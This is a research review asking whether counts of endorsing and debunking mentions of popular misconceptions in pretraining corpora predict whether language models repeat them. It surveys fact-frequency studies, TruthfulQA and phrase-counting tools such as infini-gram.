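# Does the frequency of a misconception in pretraining data predict whether a language model repeats it?

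## What is being asked, and what the rival answers predict

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after training on an enormous collection of human writing, most of it from the web. That collection, the pretraining corpus, contains popular misconceptions, or myths, which are false claims that many people believe, such as "we only use 10% of our brains". It also contains fact-checks, textbook boxes and forum replies that refute them. The question is whether we can predict if a model will repeat a myth by counting the passages in the corpus that endorse it and the passages that debunk it.

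The frequency of a misconception could predict whether a model repeats it without being the cause. A myth that is easy to believe may appear often on the web and also fit well with the rest of what a model has learned, and the model might repeat it because of that fit. Counting mentions can reveal a correlation, but showing that the mentions cause the repetition requires changing the training text.

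### From frequencies to answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

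This rule ties the model to frequencies. Suppose that a certain string of opening words occurs *n* times in the corpus, and that a certain token follows it in *k* of those places. If the model gives that token probability *q* and gives the rest to everything else, its average penalty for telling the two apart is

−(*k*/*n*) log *q* − (1 − *k*/*n*) log(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* = *k*/*n*. The best the model can do is to match the frequency, and nothing in the formula refers to whether the continuation is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a more general version of the point. If a model systematically gave some class of texts too much or too little probability, a simple rescaling would lower its penalty, so training tends to remove the mismatch. They add that large corpora often contain factual errors and that a model may replicate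 them.

Real corpora don't fit the formula neatly, because few long strings recur word for word. The model has to pool evidence from passages that resemble one another, and it isn't obvious which ones it pools. For example, the sentence "It is a myth that we only use 10% of our brains" contains the misconception word for word. It gives the model another example of "brains" following "we only use 10% of our", even though it should count as evidence against the misconception when the model answers a question about brains. Much of the disagreement between the hypotheses below is about how training on such sentences affects the model's answers.

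A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with a quiz answer, a forum argument or more questions, depending on what sort of document the question seems to begin.

Most people never use a base model. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues, followed by stages that optimise it for human or AI preferences, for instance by teaching it to prefer the better of two candidate answers. Some developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers. None of these stages trains the model to match the frequencies of web text.

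Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model. One influential view is that it adds little knowledge and mostly teaches format and style. The exam results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fit that view: the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model 74.0%. But post-training may affect misconceptions differently from exam knowledge. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), however, reports that accuracy on a test of popular misconceptions fell by an average of 25% after preference training, with the supervised stage contributing most of the fall. Whether post-training reduces or increases misconceptions therefore seems to depend on what the developers trained for.

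One of Laubrock's results bears on debunking, which often takes the form of a negation. He compared base models with their post-trained versions on true and false statements, some of them negated, and trained simple classifiers to predict whether each statement was true from the model's internal activity. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate for every model, but several base models still answered poorly, as if the information had never reached the answer. Post-training fixed this. These were plain statements in a prompt, not myths from a corpus, but the result makes it at least possible that a base model could take in a debunking and still answer with the myth. It also means that the relation between counts and answers should be easiest to see in base models, since post-training could strengthen, weaken or hide it.

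### Imitative falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gave the standard form of the idea that models repeat myths because their training text does. The paper distinguishes two reasons for a false answer. A model may have learned its training text poorly, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got a multiplication wrong. Or the model may have learned the text well and given a false answer because the text makes that answer likely. The paper calls the second kind of answer an imitative falsehood.

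TruthfulQA contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, written to provoke false answers that some people would also give. The researchers tried a first batch on the largest GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more, without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful.

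The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions. One person with internet access, who answered 250 of the questions as a human baseline, was truthful on 94%. The researchers had chosen the questions partly because GPT-3 failed them, so the 58% is a poor measure of how often the model repeated myths in general. Larger models did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. We would expect this pattern if the myth is more common than the truth in the training text, since a larger model fits that text more closely.

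Lin and colleagues had three further reasons to blame the training text. First, the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, although nobody had selected questions against them. Second, larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, so the form of the questions did not explain the trend. Third, paraphrasing the questions changed the scores little. These results make a cause in the training text likely, but the researchers inferred it from the models' answers. They did not count how often the corpus endorsed or refuted the myths, although their definition of an imitative falsehood is a claim about that frequency.

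These results come from the models of 2021. By January 2025, the most capable models often had the highest scores, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update to the benchmark. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) notes that current models come close to the human baseline on the revised version, which pairs one true answer with one false answer for each of 790 questions. It also shows that the answers alone give clues to which is true, since a simple classifier that never saw the questions told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, mainly by counting negations. The reversal of the old trend doesn't settle whether frequency matters, because newer models differ from GPT-3 in their corpora and post-training as well as in size, and any of these differences could have caused it.

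### Four hypotheses and an invented example

Counting needs definitions. An endorsing mention is a passage that presents the misconception as true, and *E* is the number of such passages in the corpus. A debunking mention presents it as false, and *D* is the number of those. A neutral mention states or reports the claim without taking a side ("a survey asked teachers whether we only use 10% of our brains"). The stance balance is

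*S* = (*E* − *D*) / (*E* + *D*),

which runs from −1, when every passage with a stance debunks the myth, to +1, when every such passage endorses it. Neutral mentions drop out of *S*, and a myth with no endorsing or debunking mentions has no stance balance at all. On the other side of the comparison stands model endorsement, the degree to which a model asserts, agrees with or presupposes the myth under some stated test.

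There are four plausible ways in which the counts and the endorsement might be related.

A model's endorsement of a misconception might depend on how often its training data mentions the misconception, whether to assert it or debunk it. On this view, the model learns which words appear together and largely ignores the context, so it associates "10%" with "brains" even when a passage mocks the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. The view is appealing partly because of research on true facts. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in the corpus. If the view is right, adding text that debunks a myth to the training data would make a model more likely to repeat the myth.

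How often a model repeats a misconception might depend only on how often its pretraining data endorses it. Debunkings tend to appear in fact-checks and lists of common errors, and a model could learn to produce them only when the prompt looks like the start of one. It would then answer a casual question the way casual text does, and that is where the endorsements are. If so, adding debunkings to the data would neither raise nor lower the rate of repetition.

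Whether a model repeats a myth might instead depend on the stance balance, with endorsing and debunking passages acting as rival answers to one question. A model that matched their frequencies exactly would endorse the myth with probability *E*/(*E* + *D*), or equivalently (1 + *S*)/2. Only the proportion would matter, so nine endorsements and one debunking would have the same effect as nine thousand and one thousand. This is very unlikely to hold for the rarest myths, which a model may not have learned at all, but it could hold for well-known ones.

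The remaining possibility is that the counts matter little beside other causes.

Three invented myths show how much the predictions of the first three hypotheses can differ. The numbers are made up, and for simplicity none of the mentions are neutral.

| Invented myth | *E* | *D* | Total mentions | *S* | Endorsement under exact frequency matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 90% |
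| B | 50,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | −0.50 | 25% |
| C | 10,000 | 290,000 | 300,000 | −0.93 | 3% |

If the model's endorsement depends on total mentions, it should endorse C most, then B, then A. If it depends on endorsing mentions, the order should be B, C, A. If it depends on the stance balance, the order should be A, B, C, the reverse of the order by total mentions. The most informative comparison is between A and C, because they have almost the same number of endorsing mentions. The model should treat them much alike if endorsing mentions matter, but rank them at opposite ends if the balance does. These predictions may be harder to tell apart for real myths, since a claim that many people repeat probably also attracts many people who correct it.

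If the counts matter little, they predict no particular order, so the case needs other evidence. Krestnikov (2026) provides some in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He held the counts equal by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability, measured against all the wrong solutions his error generator could produce. A model with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) gave the correct solution 59.0% when the errors were random, but 48.8%, effectively no preference, when they all followed one consistent false rule. The same one-to-one ratio therefore produced different results depending on the kind of error. A popular myth looks more like the consistent rule, because the people who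 repeat it all give the same wrong answer. The analogy is loose, however. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth even against random errors, the correct answer was still preferred over one false rule of a different design, and none of the experiments tested myths.

A second candidate is whether a false statement appears alongside other false statements. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) starts from the idea that falsehoods cluster in the same documents, so a model predicts better if it tracks how reliable the text has been so far. In a test on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, placing false sentences before a factual statement affected the model's predictions. If this carries over to myths, a model could endorse a myth after one prompt and reject it after another, even though the myth's frequency in its training data is fixed.

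Another possible answer is plausibility, or how true a claim sounds. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models first saw obviously true or obviously false claims, then judged surprising truths and common misconceptions. Over the course of pretraining, the models alternated between following what was true and what merely sounded true. If the mix of training text stays roughly constant over that time, a fixed stance balance can't explain these swings, though it might still explain why models do worse on some myths than others on average.

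Frequency could matter alongside any of these causes. The stance balance could explain much of the difference between myths even if the prompt, the kind of error and the post-training also have large effects.

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, found that four models endorsed far fewer myths than people do, and asked whether this was simply because the training data contained more text refuting the myths than supporting them. They pointed out that most developers do not disclose their training data, and they left the controlled experiment to future work, suggesting OLMo 2, a fully open model, as a place to start. As of 4 December 2026, no published study appears to have counted endorsing and debunking mentions of popular misconceptions separately and compared the counts with what a model endorses. The nearest studies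 are *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), which relates stances in the training data to models' stances on eight policy issues, and *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), which compares models trained on misleading, corrected or neutral posts, but only for a single family of claims about the Australian bushfires.

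## What is known about fact frequency and model accuracy

Researchers have studied the frequency of facts much more than the frequency of misconceptions. Since 2022, several groups have counted how often a training corpus mentions something and compared the count with how well a model answers questions about it. Accuracy nearly always rose with the count. But counting mentions of a myth measures something rather different from counting mentions of a fact, so the same method may not predict whether a model repeats a myth.

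### Accuracy rises with frequency

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of mostly English text. They then asked three open models trained on the Pile to add and multiply numbers below 100, usually with a few solved examples in the prompt. They summarized the results by subtracting each model's accuracy on the least frequent tenth of the numbers from its accuracy on the most frequent tenth.

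With two solved examples, GPT-J, the largest of the three models at six billion parameters, got 25.5% of the multiplications right, with a gap of 69.2 percentage points. It got 80.6% of the additions right, with a gap of 29.2 points. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher on multiplications involving 24 than on those involving 23, which appears less often in the Pile.

Even the rarest of these numbers occurs millions of times in the Pile, so the model saw all of them often. Memorisation doesn't fully explain the gap either. Razeghi and colleagues dropped the combinations that GPT-J got right more than 85% of the time, which it had probably memorised, and accuracy on the rest still depended strongly on frequency. They make no causal claim, however, and small and round numbers are probably both more common in text and easier to multiply, which would produce some of the gap even if frequency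 had no effect.

The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers also disappeared on one task, converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, GPT-J was right 99.6% of the time, so it made too few errors for frequency to predict.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) made a similar comparison for facts, but estimated frequency instead of counting it. The researchers generated about 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a database of facts, and used the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject as a rough measure of how often the web discusses it. The logarithm of page views correlated with correct answers at roughly 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model, but only at about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models gained mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with six billion parameters answered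 15% correctly and GPT-3 only 19%.

For some kinds of question, accuracy showed no trend with frequency. Models did well on questions about which country something is in, even when the subject was obscure, probably because the name often indicates the country.

### Counting documents and then deleting them

Page views measure interest in a subject, not how often text connects the subject with the answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted those connections directly. They first used entity linking, in which software recognises the people, places and things in a text and matches each to an entry in a reference database. Linking five corpora, 2.1 terabytes in all, took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

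They also ran it over the questions and answers in two quiz datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they picked one entity from the answer and the entity in the question that appeared with it most often in the corpus. The relevant document count is the number of documents that mention both. For a question about where Dante was born, it is the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

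A document can mention Dante and Florence without any information about where he was born. To see how often this happens, the researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some useful information, and 40% did not help.

The count still predicted accuracy. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about ten thousand. Counting all documents that mention the subject, or all that mention the answer, predicted accuracy less well. Neither of these counts correlated with accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

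Questions about rare facts may be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human raters, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This is weaker evidence against the possibility than it seems, because the raters had the background text in front of them. Their scores measure how well they read, while the models had to answer from memory.

The retraining experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of filtered web pages. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), sampled 100 questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a new model on the rest of C4. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. Both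 models did badly on questions that had few.

This supports a causal claim because it compares two models, trained on different text, on the same questions. Question difficulty therefore can't explain the drop, whereas it could explain a correlation across questions that differ in both frequency and difficulty.

The experiment is flawed because the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the new model trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Comparing the drop in accuracy on the affected questions with the drop on questions whose documents were kept would have shown how much came from the shorter training. The deletions also reduced each count to zero, so the experiment shows that the documents matter but not how much each additional document adds to accuracy.

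### Frequency and how a model stores facts

The models in these studies are now several generations old, and their scores are out of date. More recent work has looked for the effect of frequency inside the model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, used OLMo, a family of models whose developers make it possible to reconstruct the training text in its original order. The researchers could therefore count how often a subject and an object had appeared together by any checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one point in training.

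They compared these counts with how simply the model encodes a relation between subjects and objects. When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", its internal activity at the name is a list of numbers, *s*. They looked for a fixed rule, *Ws* + *b*, that turns *s* into the activity from which the model produces "trumpet". If the same *W* and *b* also lead from Cat Stevens to "guitar", the model encodes the relation linearly. To test a rule, they used it to edit the activity at one name so that the model would produce another person's instrument, and recorded how often this worked.

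The success rate for a relation correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of the average number of times its subjects and objects had appeared together. The correlation was lower with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once the pairs had appeared together about 1,100 times for GPT-J, 2,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 4,400 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. These thresholds were the same whether the models reached them early or late in training.

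Models can still be accurate below these thresholds. The larger OLMo model correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, even though the stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The thresholds also describe relations with many subjects and objects, whereas a myth is usually a single claim, so it's unclear how to apply them to myths.

### When the more frequent answer is wrong

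Frequency correlates with correct answers in all of these studies, so they offer only indirect evidence about false ones. But if a model relies on which words appear together, it should sometimes give a wrong answer because that answer appears with the subject more often than the right one.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to show without retraining a model that its predictions depend on how often words appear together in the training text. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago are so often mentioned together, even though the sentence says "born".

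The researchers drew a diagram of which quantities they believed influence which others, and used it to decide what to hold constant. If *Z* stands for the quantities held constant, the effect of *X* on *Y* follows from

P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *Z* = *z*) P(*Z* = *z*),

where the sum runs over the values of *Z*, and do(*X*) means that someone sets *X* deliberately instead of merely observing it. In the Obama case, *X* is whether a place is the one that appears with the subject most often, *Y* is whether the model chooses that place, and *Z* is the number of times the two appear together. The method thus compares cases with the same raw count, some of which have a stronger rival and some of which don't.

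They found significant effects in the 32 models they examined, for this shortcut and for two others: repeating a memorised sentence, and choosing the word that most often follows a phrase such as "was born in", regardless of the subject. However, the estimates are reliable only if the diagram is correct. If it leaves out something that affects both the counts and the answers, the estimates will include an effect that the counts don't have.

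Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, examined the wrong answers models give. They use the example of an invented corpus in which Canada appears with Toronto in 246 documents and with Ottawa in only 19. A model that relied on these counts would name Toronto as the capital, even if no document said it was.

The study tested this in practice on facts covering 41 relations, such as "capital of" and "owned by", written as sentences with the answer missing. It gave the sentences to GPT-J and three smaller models trained on the Pile, and counted how many documents in the Pile contain both the subject and each possible answer.

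A simple rule that ignored what the sentence asked was right about 60% of the time. It chose the word that appeared in the most documents with the subject, from among the words that are correct answers for that relation. GPT-J was right equally often when given the same choice of words. The two could be right about different facts, so the equal scores don't prove that GPT-J follows the rule, but they show that a model could score well on this test with very little understanding of the sentences.

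GPT-J's mistakes include some that look just like the Toronto example. It gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs, which shares 5,167 documents with Google and 1,744 with Nokia, the correct answer. It also placed *La Promesse*, a Belgian film, in France, which appears with the title in 3,420 documents against 87 for Belgium. Overall, the wrong answer shared more documents with the subject than the right answer did in 38% of GPT-J's failures. The share depended heavily on how rare the right answer was:

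| Probability of the right answer, given the subject | Probability of GPT-J's wrong answer, given the subject | Failures in which the wrong answer was more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.42 | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.38 | 15% |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 42% |
| 0.18 | 0.31 | 56% |
| 0.09 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 95% |

The first two columns give the average probability that a document about the subject contains each answer. The last column would rise even if GPT-J guessed at random, because almost any word will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does.

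The middle column is better evidence. GPT-J's wrong answers appeared fairly often with the subject, even when the right answer very rarely did. But places such as London and France appear in documents about almost everything, so GPT-J may have given such answers partly because they are common in general. In the remaining 62% of failures, the wrong answer was no more frequent than the right one, so those failures must have another explanation.

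Kang and Choi also trained the models further on 70% of the facts. Accuracy on the remaining facts rose, but it was still lowest for facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together in the Pile. The models had trouble learning such facts even when the extra training included them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same pattern, although their training data are not public, so the researchers used counts from the Pile instead.

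Something similar still happens in recent models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. The models chose the wrong scientist on 2.50% to 37.23% of 2,925 questions, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

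One example from Hu and colleagues involves a negation, as debunkings often do. It describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Einstein, but a model may still answer "Einstein" because text so often links him with the theory. They explain such errors with a mathematical model in which the more frequent association determines the answer. But that model assumes that the prompt doesn't change the odds between the two candidates, so their explanation is largely circular.

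### The singleton bound

There is also a theorem that links a count directly to a rate of error. Kalai and colleagues proved it for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern would allow a model to work out the answer. Suppose that the training data consist of *N* statements of such facts, all of them correct. A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once, and the singleton rate, *sr*, is the number of singletons divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

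*sr* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *m* is the number of possible wrong answers and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the frequencies in its training data. For birthdays, *m* is 364. If the singleton rate is 20% and *N* is 100 million, the second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with *δ* close to zero must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

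The reasoning builds on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. So a corpus in which many people's birthdays appear only once probably leaves out many other people's. A model that imitates the corpus will still produce birthdays for those people, but it can only guess the dates.

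The bound concerns rare facts and does not predict errors about a claim that appears thousands of times. It also assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, so the errors it predicts come from missing information, whereas a model can learn a popular myth directly from its training data. Kalai and colleagues discuss misconceptions separately, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but do not analyze them formally.

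### What carries over to misconceptions

Most popular myths are probably common enough for a model to have learned them and something about their refutations, which makes it harder to find a correlation between a myth's frequency and whether the model repeats it. The studies of facts compared items whose counts differed by factors of a thousand or more. A list of famous myths may cover a much narrower range, which would weaken the correlation even if frequency mattered just as much.

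People who misremember where Dante was born will probably name various cities, so no single wrong answer becomes common, whereas a myth's wrong answer is always the same, like the consistent errors in Krestnikov's experiments. More text about a myth could therefore make a model more likely to give either the true answer or the false one, and we can't infer which from the finding that accuracy rises with frequency.

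This correlation also doesn't show whether accuracy depends on all mentions of a fact or only on those that affirm it. Almost every passage that makes a claim about Dante's birthplace affirms that it was Florence, so the two counts are nearly the same and would correlate with accuracy about equally well.

The evidence counts against the strictest version of the stance-balance hypothesis, under which accuracy depends only on the proportion of texts that support a claim rather than dispute it. Models are much more accurate on famous facts than on obscure ones, even though the balance is about the same for both because hardly anyone disputes either.

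For a myth, a relevant document count would add endorsements, debunkings and neutral mentions together. Kang and Choi's results suggest that a model might do something similar. Suppose a model always gave the answer that shares the most documents with the subject. An endorsement, or a debunking that calls the claim a myth without giving the truth, would add one document to the false answer's total. A debunking that also gives the truth would add one to both answers' totals.

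The invented myth C from earlier has 10,000 endorsements and 290,000 debunkings. Even if every debunking gives the correct answer, the false answer appears in all 300,000 documents and the correct one in 290,000. The model would therefore repeat the myth, even though debunkings outnumber endorsements 29 to 1. Only documents that give the correct answer without mentioning the myth could change this.

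Models are unlikely to be that crude, since the ones Koopman and Zuccon tested endorsed far fewer myths than people do, although post-training may be part of the reason. The more modest conclusion, that frequent association can pull a model towards a false answer, does apply to myths. It gives some support to the hypothesis that every mention of a myth, including a debunking, makes a model more likely to repeat it.

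Retraining experiments showed that deleting documents can take away a model's correct answer, so documents that spread a myth probably also affect whether a model repeats it. But deleting every document that mentions a myth would remove both endorsements and refutations, and would not show the effect of each. Experiments that insert false claims into training text are a more direct test.

Kandpal and colleagues compared the relevant document counts of TriviaQA questions across different corpora and found very similar rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among the four corpora other than Wikipedia. Counts from a public corpus might therefore be a reasonable guide to counts in a model's secret training data. It is less certain that a public corpus is a guide to the balance between pages that endorse a myth and pages that debunk it. If a developer filters out low-quality pages, and those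 pages endorse myths more often than the rest of the web does, the balance could shift considerably towards debunking even if the ranking of myths by total mentions stays much the same.

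## Choosing the myths and counting their mentions

To test the hypotheses on real myths, a researcher needs a sample of myths and a count of how often each appears in a corpus. Search engines can now count a phrase in trillions of words within seconds. The harder tasks are choosing the myths, deciding which phrases to search for, and interpreting the hits.

### Which myths to count

The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and three colleagues refuted 50 myths in their 2010 book *50 Great Myths of Popular Psychology*, starting with the claim that most people use only 10% of their brains. The book states each myth as a sentence that is easy to search for, but 50 myths from one field make a small sample.

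TruthfulQA is larger and covers more fields. However, it consists of questions, so someone has to write down the myth behind each one. It also excludes many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly. As a result, it probably has too few myths that are common in pretraining data but that a model doesn't repeat. Such myths would be evidence against a link between frequency and repetition.

Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions has hundreds of entries from many fields. Its editors word them as corrections, so a researcher has to reconstruct the myth from each correction.

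All three lists are biased because they include only myths that somebody has debunked. Lilienfeld and his colleagues chose myths in order to refute them, Wikipedia's editors ask for a reliable source that calls the claim a misconception, and TruthfulQA required a source for each true answer. The lists therefore omit false beliefs that nobody has corrected. Those beliefs would have a stance balance close to +1, so a model should repeat them most if the balance matters. Omitting them narrows the range of *S* in the sample, which makes any relation harder to detect.

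One remedy would be to collect claims before checking whether they are true. For example, a researcher could randomly sample statements from popular health books, ask experts which are false, and only then look for debunkings.

The sample also needs true claims that appear about as often as the myths. Suppose a model agrees with 60% of the most common myths and 20% of the rarest. It may have learned the common myths as facts, or it may agree with any sentence that looks familiar. True claims help distinguish these explanations, because a model that relies on familiarity should also reject many rare truths. They also help identify a model that agrees with every claim it is given.

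True claims that many people deny are better controls than ordinary facts, which hardly anyone disputes. One example is that 0.999... (with the nines going on forever) equals 1. Like a myth, this claim has both supporters and opponents.

### How infini-gram counts a phrase

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, described a search engine that counts phrases of any length in corpora of trillions of tokens. It relies on a suffix array. A suffix is the part of a text from some word to the end, so a text of eight words has eight suffixes. The suffix array lists where each suffix starts, in the alphabetical order of the suffixes. For the text "we use ten percent yet we use all", it looks like this:

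| Rank | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | all |
| 2 | 4 | percent yet we use all |
| 3 | 3 | ten percent yet we use all |
| 4 | 7 | use all |
| 5 | 2 | use ten percent yet we use all |
| 6 | 6 | we use all |
| 7 | 1 | we use ten percent yet we use all |
| 8 | 5 | yet we use all |

The suffixes that begin with a given phrase are next to each other in the list, so the engine only needs to find the first and the last. It finds each one with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list that could contain it.

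To count "we use", one search looks for the first suffix that begins with those words. It checks rank 4, "use all", which comes before "we use" alphabetically, so it rules out ranks 1 to 4. Rank 6 begins with "we use" and rank 5 doesn't, so the first match is at rank 6. The other search finds the first suffix after all the matches, at rank 8. The count is 8 − 6 = 2.

About 41 halvings narrow 1.4 trillion suffixes down to one. Liu and colleagues report that a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average on RedPajama, an open corpus of about that size, and the length of the phrase makes almost no difference. Each entry in the array also points to a place in the text, so the user can read the passages as well as count them.

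The real index sorts tokens by their numerical codes instead of sorting words alphabetically, but the principle is the same. It takes up seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its entry in the suffix array. For RedPajama, that comes to about 10 terabytes.

### Compressing the index

Storing the index becomes a problem for larger collections. With earlier methods, an index of an Internet-sized text would cost about $500,000 a month to store, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the size with a compressed structure called an FM-index. Their index is 44% of the size of the corpus, whereas they put an ordinary suffix array at about six times the size of the corpus.

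The FM-index does not store the sorted suffixes. It mainly stores the character that comes before each of them. Here are the suffixes of "banana", with # marking the end of the text:

| Row | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | a |
| 2 | a# | n |
| 3 | ana# | n |
| 4 | anana# | b |
| 5 | banana# | # |
| 6 | na# | a |
| 7 | nana# | a |

To count "ana", the engine works backwards from the last letter. The suffixes that begin with "a" are in rows 2 to 4. Two of them follow an "n" in the text, so "na" occurs twice. The suffixes that begin with "na" are in rows 6 and 7, and both follow an "a", so "ana" also occurs twice.

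The engine can find rows 6 and 7 without storing the suffixes because the first "n" in the right-hand column belongs to the first suffix that begins with "n", the second "n" to the second, and so on. The right-hand column is therefore enough to rebuild the whole text. It also compresses well, since common characters can have short codes. The index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others as needed.

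With this method, Xu and colleagues indexed 83 terabytes of text in 99 days on a single machine, but searches can be slow. A query of up to ten characters takes at most about 0.4 seconds, while one of 1,000 characters takes 25 seconds on the largest corpus. Unlike the original infini-gram, the engine also can't efficiently find passages where two phrases occur near each other.

### Counting documents and tracing answers

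*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of tools called WIMBD and uses them to analyse ten corpora. The search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. It can therefore count both the documents that mention a phrase and the phrase's total occurrences, and it accepts queries that combine several phrases. WIMBD also counts pages by website and finds duplicates across entire corpora, both of which affect how we should interpret a myth's count.

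OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's answer instead of a phrase the researcher chooses. It searches for the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. If a model endorses the ten-percent myth, OLMoTrace can show pages with the same wording, but it doesn't count how many pages endorse or debunk the myth. Its developers also warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer.

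An idea can be in the training data even when a search finds no match. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables and functions in pieces of code, then tried to trace the code to its source. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on how highly it ranked the true source. Each new name broke the code into short fragments that also occurred in many other documents. Rewording a myth could make it harder to trace for the same reason.

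### Matching a corpus to a model

A count is most useful when it comes from the text the model trained on. The table lists open models trained on each corpus, along with the corpus sizes given in *API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram's public search service.

| Indexed corpus | Documents | Tokens | Open models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 211 million | 383 billion | GPT-Neo, GPT-J, Pythia |
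| C4 | 365 million | 198 billion | T5 |
| RedPajama | 931 million | 1.39 trillion | RedPajama-INCITE |
| Dolma 1.7 | 3.40 billion | 2.60 trillion | OLMo 7B, April 2024 version |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | 3.08 billion | 4.58 trillion | OLMo 2, in pretraining |
| Full training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 3.16 billion | 4.61 trillion | OLMo 2 32B Instruct |

Pythia is a good choice for a first study because its developers trained models of many sizes on the same text, the Pile, in the same order. They also trained a second set on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed, and counts from the ordinary Pile would be too high for those models.

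OLMo 2 is newer, and infini-gram covers its later training stages too. Its post-training data amount to only 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the total, so a refutation there would barely change a myth's overall count even if it had a strong effect on the model. Subtracting a myth's count in OLMo-mix-1124 from its count in the full training data gives the number of mentions in the later stages. As of June 2026, infini-gram listed no index for OLMo 3.

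A count "in Dolma" is also hard to reproduce unless the researcher names the version, because infini-gram's developers replaced their index of Dolma 1.6 with one of Dolma 1.7 (*Changelog*, 2024).

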